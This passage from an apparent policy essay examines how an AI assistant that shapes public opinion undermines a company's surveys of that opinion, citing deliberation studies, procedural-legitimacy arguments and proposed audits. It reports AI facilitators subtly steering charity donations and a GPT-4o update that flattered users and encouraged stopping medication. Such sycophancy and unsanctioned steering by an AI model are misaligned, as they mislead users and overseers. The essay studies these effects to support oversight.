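Efficacy alone does not reveal the drift, and it can make the drift worse. The drift continues because the company surveys the public and retrains the assistant every round, which keeps the assistant 5 points ahead of the public. If the company did this only every ten rounds, the assistant would stay still in between and the public would gradually catch up. With no anchor, support would then reach about 58 per cent after 40 rounds instead of 65. If the company never repeated the survey, support could not rise above 50. Under a criterion that rewards promptness, the company that surveys and retrains most often would score best.

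### Deliberation also shapes opinion

The company could replace its survey with a deliberation, in which people study the subject and hear other views before they answer. But Anicker (2023), in *Deliberative Procedures as Social Technology*, argues that deliberative procedures are themselves a technology for shaping opinion. Most of them exist to form preferences rather than make decisions. He thinks researchers have judged them too much by the ideals behind them and too little by their effects, including unintended ones.

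His main example is EuroPolis, a Deliberative Poll held in 2009. Organisers of a Deliberative Poll survey a random sample, send participants briefing materials, bring them together for moderated discussions and question sessions with experts, and then survey them again. At EuroPolis, 348 people discussed migration and climate change. The process that produced the briefing materials would score well on throughput. Independent experts wrote the first draft, other experts and politicians from every political group in the European Parliament revised it over three rounds, and a scientific board approved the final version.

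Anicker counted the arguments for and against each policy in the part of the materials on migration, and found that 32 of the 33 treated migration as a matter of costs, economic benefits or labour market needs. The arguments used the word "workers" for migrants 30 times and "people" once, and cultural integration was declared out of scope. A participant who cared mainly about refugees' rights, or about how her town was changing, would have found almost nothing on either.

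The moderators also affected the discussion. Because they decided who spoke next, participants tended to address them instead of one another. Nobody could simply interrupt, so staying silent no longer implied agreement and people had less need to object. Moderators are not allowed to rule on who is right, which makes a heated argument risky for them. Anicker thinks they therefore tend to treat each statement as a personal experience that deserves respect. André Bächtiger and Marlène Gerber studied four of the 25 groups, chosen because their members disagreed, and found almost no sustained argument.

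Anicker's count shows that a process can pass every formal check while its content is lopsided, though it covers only four groups and he doesn't show that the briefing materials pushed anyone towards an economic view of migration. If the AI company wrote the briefing for its own deliberation on assisted dying, it would be shaping people's opinions a second time before citing them.

His findings also complicate the use of deliberation as a yardstick for AI. *DeliberationBench* (2026) randomly assigned people to discuss proposals from earlier Deliberative Polls with an AI model or to chat with it about travel, then compared the resulting changes in opinion with those in the polls. If an assistant moves people in the same direction as a well-run deliberation, that is some reason to think its influence is benign. But an assistant that discussed migration only in terms of costs and jobs might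 match EuroPolis closely.

### When AI helps to run the deliberation

Deliberation is also expensive. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland note that citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, and that even well-funded Deliberative Polls reach only a few hundred people. They want AI to summarise contributions, moderate discussions and prompt people to reflect, while leaving the decisions to humans. That would let organisers consult far more people, but it would also bring AI into the procedure meant to correct for AI's influence.

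A randomised trial gives some reason for optimism (Li, Qian and colleagues, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, October 2026). In groups of three, 1,173 Americans discussed a disputed policy, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked neutral questions about what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others considered similar questions alone in writing, and a third set watched an unrelated video.

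The groups that had talked to the chatbot had better discussions, judged by how well people justified their views and how respectfully they treated opposing ones. About 62 per cent of these groups scored above the median group that had watched the video. The benefit came from groups whose members disagreed. The same AI model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so its scores may have favoured the kind of argument it had encouraged. The researchers did check its scores against those of another Google model and had people review 108 messages.

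The chatbot seems to have affected when people changed their ratings more than how much. During the reflection stage, 30 per cent of its users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23 per cent of those who wrote alone and 17 per cent of those who watched the video. By the end of the group discussion, the average change was almost the same in size and direction across all three conditions, which eases the worry that the chatbot steered opinion. But the most extreme members of each group also drew closer together, by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale after the chatbot and 0.37 after the video. That could mean people understood one another better, or that dissent was fading.

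People who reflected alone ended up with slightly more extreme positions than those who had watched the video. This matters for the reflection test because if a company simply tells people to think it over alone, some may become surer of what they already believe.

An earlier study, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), found more steering. Groups of three spent five minutes discussing how to divide real donations between charities. In the larger of two experiments, with 675 people, each group had one discussion with an AI facilitator that summarised, one with a facilitator that looked for problems such as unexplained opinions and asked questions, and one without AI. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they changed where some of the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 3.8 percentage points less with the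 summarising facilitator than without AI, and 5.5 points less with the questioning one.

Transcripts suggest that the facilitators often repeated someone's proposed split, which could make an unusual proposal look like the natural starting point. The study was not designed to test for steering, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, these facilitators had no instructions to favour any charity.

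Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it helped everyone be heard, although turns were no more evenly shared than without one. They also trusted the process more in the conditions where the AI shifted the outcome. Schmidt and Wood treat trust as a foundation of throughput legitimacy, but here it would have been a misleading sign of legitimacy.

Other designs have AI write a group's conclusions. The best known is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements from participants' written opinions, predicts which draft the group will endorse and revises it after criticism. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56 per cent of participants preferred its statements, and the system incorporated dissenting views. The same paper reports Palomo Hernández's objection that choosing what such a system optimises already assumes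 a view of what deliberation is for. On assisted dying, a system seeking broad endorsement might produce "Everyone deserves dignity at the end of life", which both sides could sign but which leaves their disagreement unresolved.

Other systems may preserve dissent less well. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland cite research showing that AI summaries often underrepresent minority views. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that an AI system could inform a discussion from a balanced set of material vetted in advance. But whoever vets it will face the same choices as the people who wrote the EuroPolis briefing.

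AI can also affect who takes part in a deliberation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join one if AI helped to run it, especially if they were sceptical about AI. These sceptics probably use AI less than other people, so a deliberation that AI helps to run could lose many of the participants whose opinions AI has influenced least.

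### A failure that anyone could predict

The company might accept all of this and reply that every procedure makes mistakes. Many philosophers hold that a mistaken decision can be legitimate if it came from a sound procedure. David Estlund compares democracy to a jury, arguing that a jailer should not release a prisoner just because she suspects the jury got it wrong. He requires only that a procedure do better than chance at reaching the right result, and he counts its remaining errors as honest mistakes.

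Monaghan (2022), in *The Limits of Instrumental Proceduralism*, thinks this is too lenient. He argues that a procedure must be highly reliable, that its failures must not fall mainly on one group, and that a result is not legitimate if it comes from a predictable failure. For example, a world map in the common Mercator projection reliably shows that Germany is larger than Belgium. But it stretches land far from the equator, so Greenland looks about as big as Africa. Someone who relies on the map to compare Greenland with Africa has little or no justification for his belief, even if he has never heard of the distortion.

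Courts can similarly overturn a conviction if the defendant shows that an incompetent lawyer caused it, even if the jury was honest. Monaghan concludes that an error can disqualify a result even when nobody is to blame for it.

A survey of users is reliable on whether they want shorter answers, but less so on assisted dying if the assistant has spent a year discussing the subject with them. The persuasion experiments make it possible to predict at least the direction of this error. Monaghan's argument therefore applies to a company that ignores the assistant's effect on the survey answers, even if nobody there wanted to persuade anyone.

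But the failure has to make a difference to the outcome. One of Monaghan's examples is the 2016 presidential election in Florida, where Donald Trump won by about 113,000 votes while 1.5 million people could not vote because of criminal convictions. If the margin had been 3 million, barring them would still have been unfair but could not have changed the winner. By the earlier rough estimate, single conversations held months before the survey would have raised average agreement by about half a percentage point. That would hardly threaten a majority of 58 per cent, but it could overturn one of 50.3 per cent. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, and the company can't assume otherwise.

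A procedure's failures can also harm some people more than others. If the assistant draws everyone's opinions towards the average, the most harm falls on dissenters, such as disability campaigners who fear that patients will feel pressure to die. Monaghan thinks that people who bear most of a procedure's failures can fairly reject its results.

His argument assumes that there is a right answer for the procedure to find. A defendant either committed the crime or didn't, but a survey about values may have no such answer. The company could say that its survey didn't fail because it correctly recorded what people now think. Anyone who disagrees has to explain what the survey should have recorded instead. The most plausible answer is what people would think without any influence they would reject if they knew about it, and that depends on how they formed their opinions.

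### Does a fair process contain an origin test?

This suggests a general argument about throughput legitimacy:

1. A process is defective if it ignores a predictable failure that could change its result.
2. When a company consults people whom its own AI system has influenced, their answers can predictably reflect that influence.
3. To take account of this, the process has to ask how the company influenced them.
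4. That is a question about the origin of their preferences.
5. So a throughput standard that can handle feedback includes an origin test.

Someone who wants to keep the standards separate could assign the question to input legitimacy instead, since it concerns what people bring to the process. But the assistant's conversations are part of what the company does. They result from its last decision about values and help produce the opinions it will consult for the next one. If throughput covers how officials treat interest groups, it should also cover how a company treats the people it surveys. Either way, the company would still have to answer the question.

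A more serious worry is that asking about origins brings back the no-influence test, which nobody's preferences could pass.

The best reply is that the condition concerns the company's conduct, which auditors can check. Courts take a similar approach to jurors. A judge accepts that jurors have learned about crime from their families and from newspapers. But if the defendant's brother takes a juror to dinner during the trial, the judge can remove her without working out what she would otherwise have believed.

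An auditor could similarly ask what the assistant told people about assisted dying, whether the company measured any slant in the answers and published the result, whether critics could reply, and whether the company checked how much those answers had changed the survey results. Companies can keep records of all these things. The auditor would not have to decide whether any respondent's opinion was her own.

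This makes the origin test weak, in that a company can pass it even if its assistant has changed many minds. Suppose the assistant gave people accurate and balanced information, the company disclosed the effect, and opponents had a fair chance to respond. The resulting opinions would still fail the independence test but would pass a conduct test. The conduct test seems to give the better result, since the health ministry that publicised the harm of smoke in pubs would pass it too.

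The reply has gaps. An auditor who checked only formal steps would have approved the EuroPolis briefing, so someone has to read what the assistant tells people and judge whether it is balanced, and reasonable auditors could disagree about that. Results can also be distorted despite good conduct. In the simple model, an assistant with no tilt still reduces disagreement, and a rival company's assistant might also have influenced the respondents.

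A test based only on blame would miss both of these problems. Monaghan's point about blameless errors suggests a broader test that also covers whether the company looked for distortion from any source and took account of what it found. That requires measuring effects on groups of people. A change in the average or spread of opinion can show that something has happened without anyone judging whether a particular person's view is pure.

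### Which safeguards are worth their cost?

Measuring and publishing the tilt is probably the cheapest safeguard. Testers can put the same questions to an assistant many times and compare its answers with the recorded target. They also need to test how it edits and summarises, because Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models' stated opinions only moderately predicted the slant of their edits. The company shouldn't do this testing itself, so it would need to pay an outside tester and give it access. There is little direct evidence on whether learning about a tilt makes users less susceptible to it, so disclosure is better justified as a way to make the company correct the tilt than as protection for users.

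Comparison groups cost more but measure AI's influence on opinion directly. A study could give a randomly chosen group of users a version of the AI that explains only the law and the medical facts on assisted dying, then survey them and the other users several months later. Researchers already use random control groups in persuasion experiments. This would be better than comparing users with people who avoid AI, because those people differ from users in other ways and their numbers will probably shrink.

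Smaller effects take many more people to detect. Suppose people's answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 30 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point shift by the usual statistical standard, the company would need about 3,500 people in each group. For a half-point shift, it would need about 56,000. The company's survey of 10,000 could find a moderate effect but would probably miss a small one that might still decide a close result. The method would also underestimate the assistant's total influence if people in the comparison group read posts that the full assistant had edited.

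In the simple model, repeated consultation drives the drift, because each new survey becomes the next target. Keeping the first target would limit the drift but also preserve the prejudices people held at the time. A sensible compromise is to move the target only as far as opinion in the comparison group has moved. If support rose from 45 to 51 per cent among ordinary users but only to 48 in the comparison group, the new target would be 48. The company could argue for 51 if users still supported the change after learning how the assistant had influenced them. Nobody seems to have tried this rule in practice.

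Competing AI systems can supply the outside views that the reflection test requires, without companies having to organise them. But they help only if people consult more than one. In the experiment that Törnberg and colleagues draw on, 71 per cent of participants returned to a model they had preferred earlier. Feedback from each system's own users can then push rival systems further apart. In a small test, two copies of a model disagreed on about 21 per cent of questions when 10 simulated users gave feedback on each question, and on about 33 per cent when 50 did.

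Pooling feedback can limit this divergence, but it would make systems more alike and so weaken the main benefit of having several. The pooled opinions could themselves reflect AI influence, and rival companies would have to share commercially valuable data. For the company's survey, it would be better to have several systems with different sources of feedback and to encourage people to use more than one.

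Public reporting after a model's release can find problems that nobody thought to test for. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Users complained online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew it about a week later. Social media exposed the fault in this case because it was widespread and often funny. Dai and colleagues want a permanent system in which people report specific experiences and an administrator looks for patterns that require action, much as American health agencies collect reports of vaccine side effects. They know of no such public system in mainstream use for AI.

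Such a system would be poor at measuring influence on opinion, because people the assistant has persuaded have nothing to complain about. The reports would come mainly from people who still disagree with it. If hundreds of hospice workers reported that the assistant rarely mentioned palliative care, testers would know where to look, but not how many minds it had changed. An outside body should run the system, since a company that ran its own could decide which complaints formed a pattern. That body would also have to watch for organised campaigns, as opponents of assisted dying could file a thousand reports about a fair answer.
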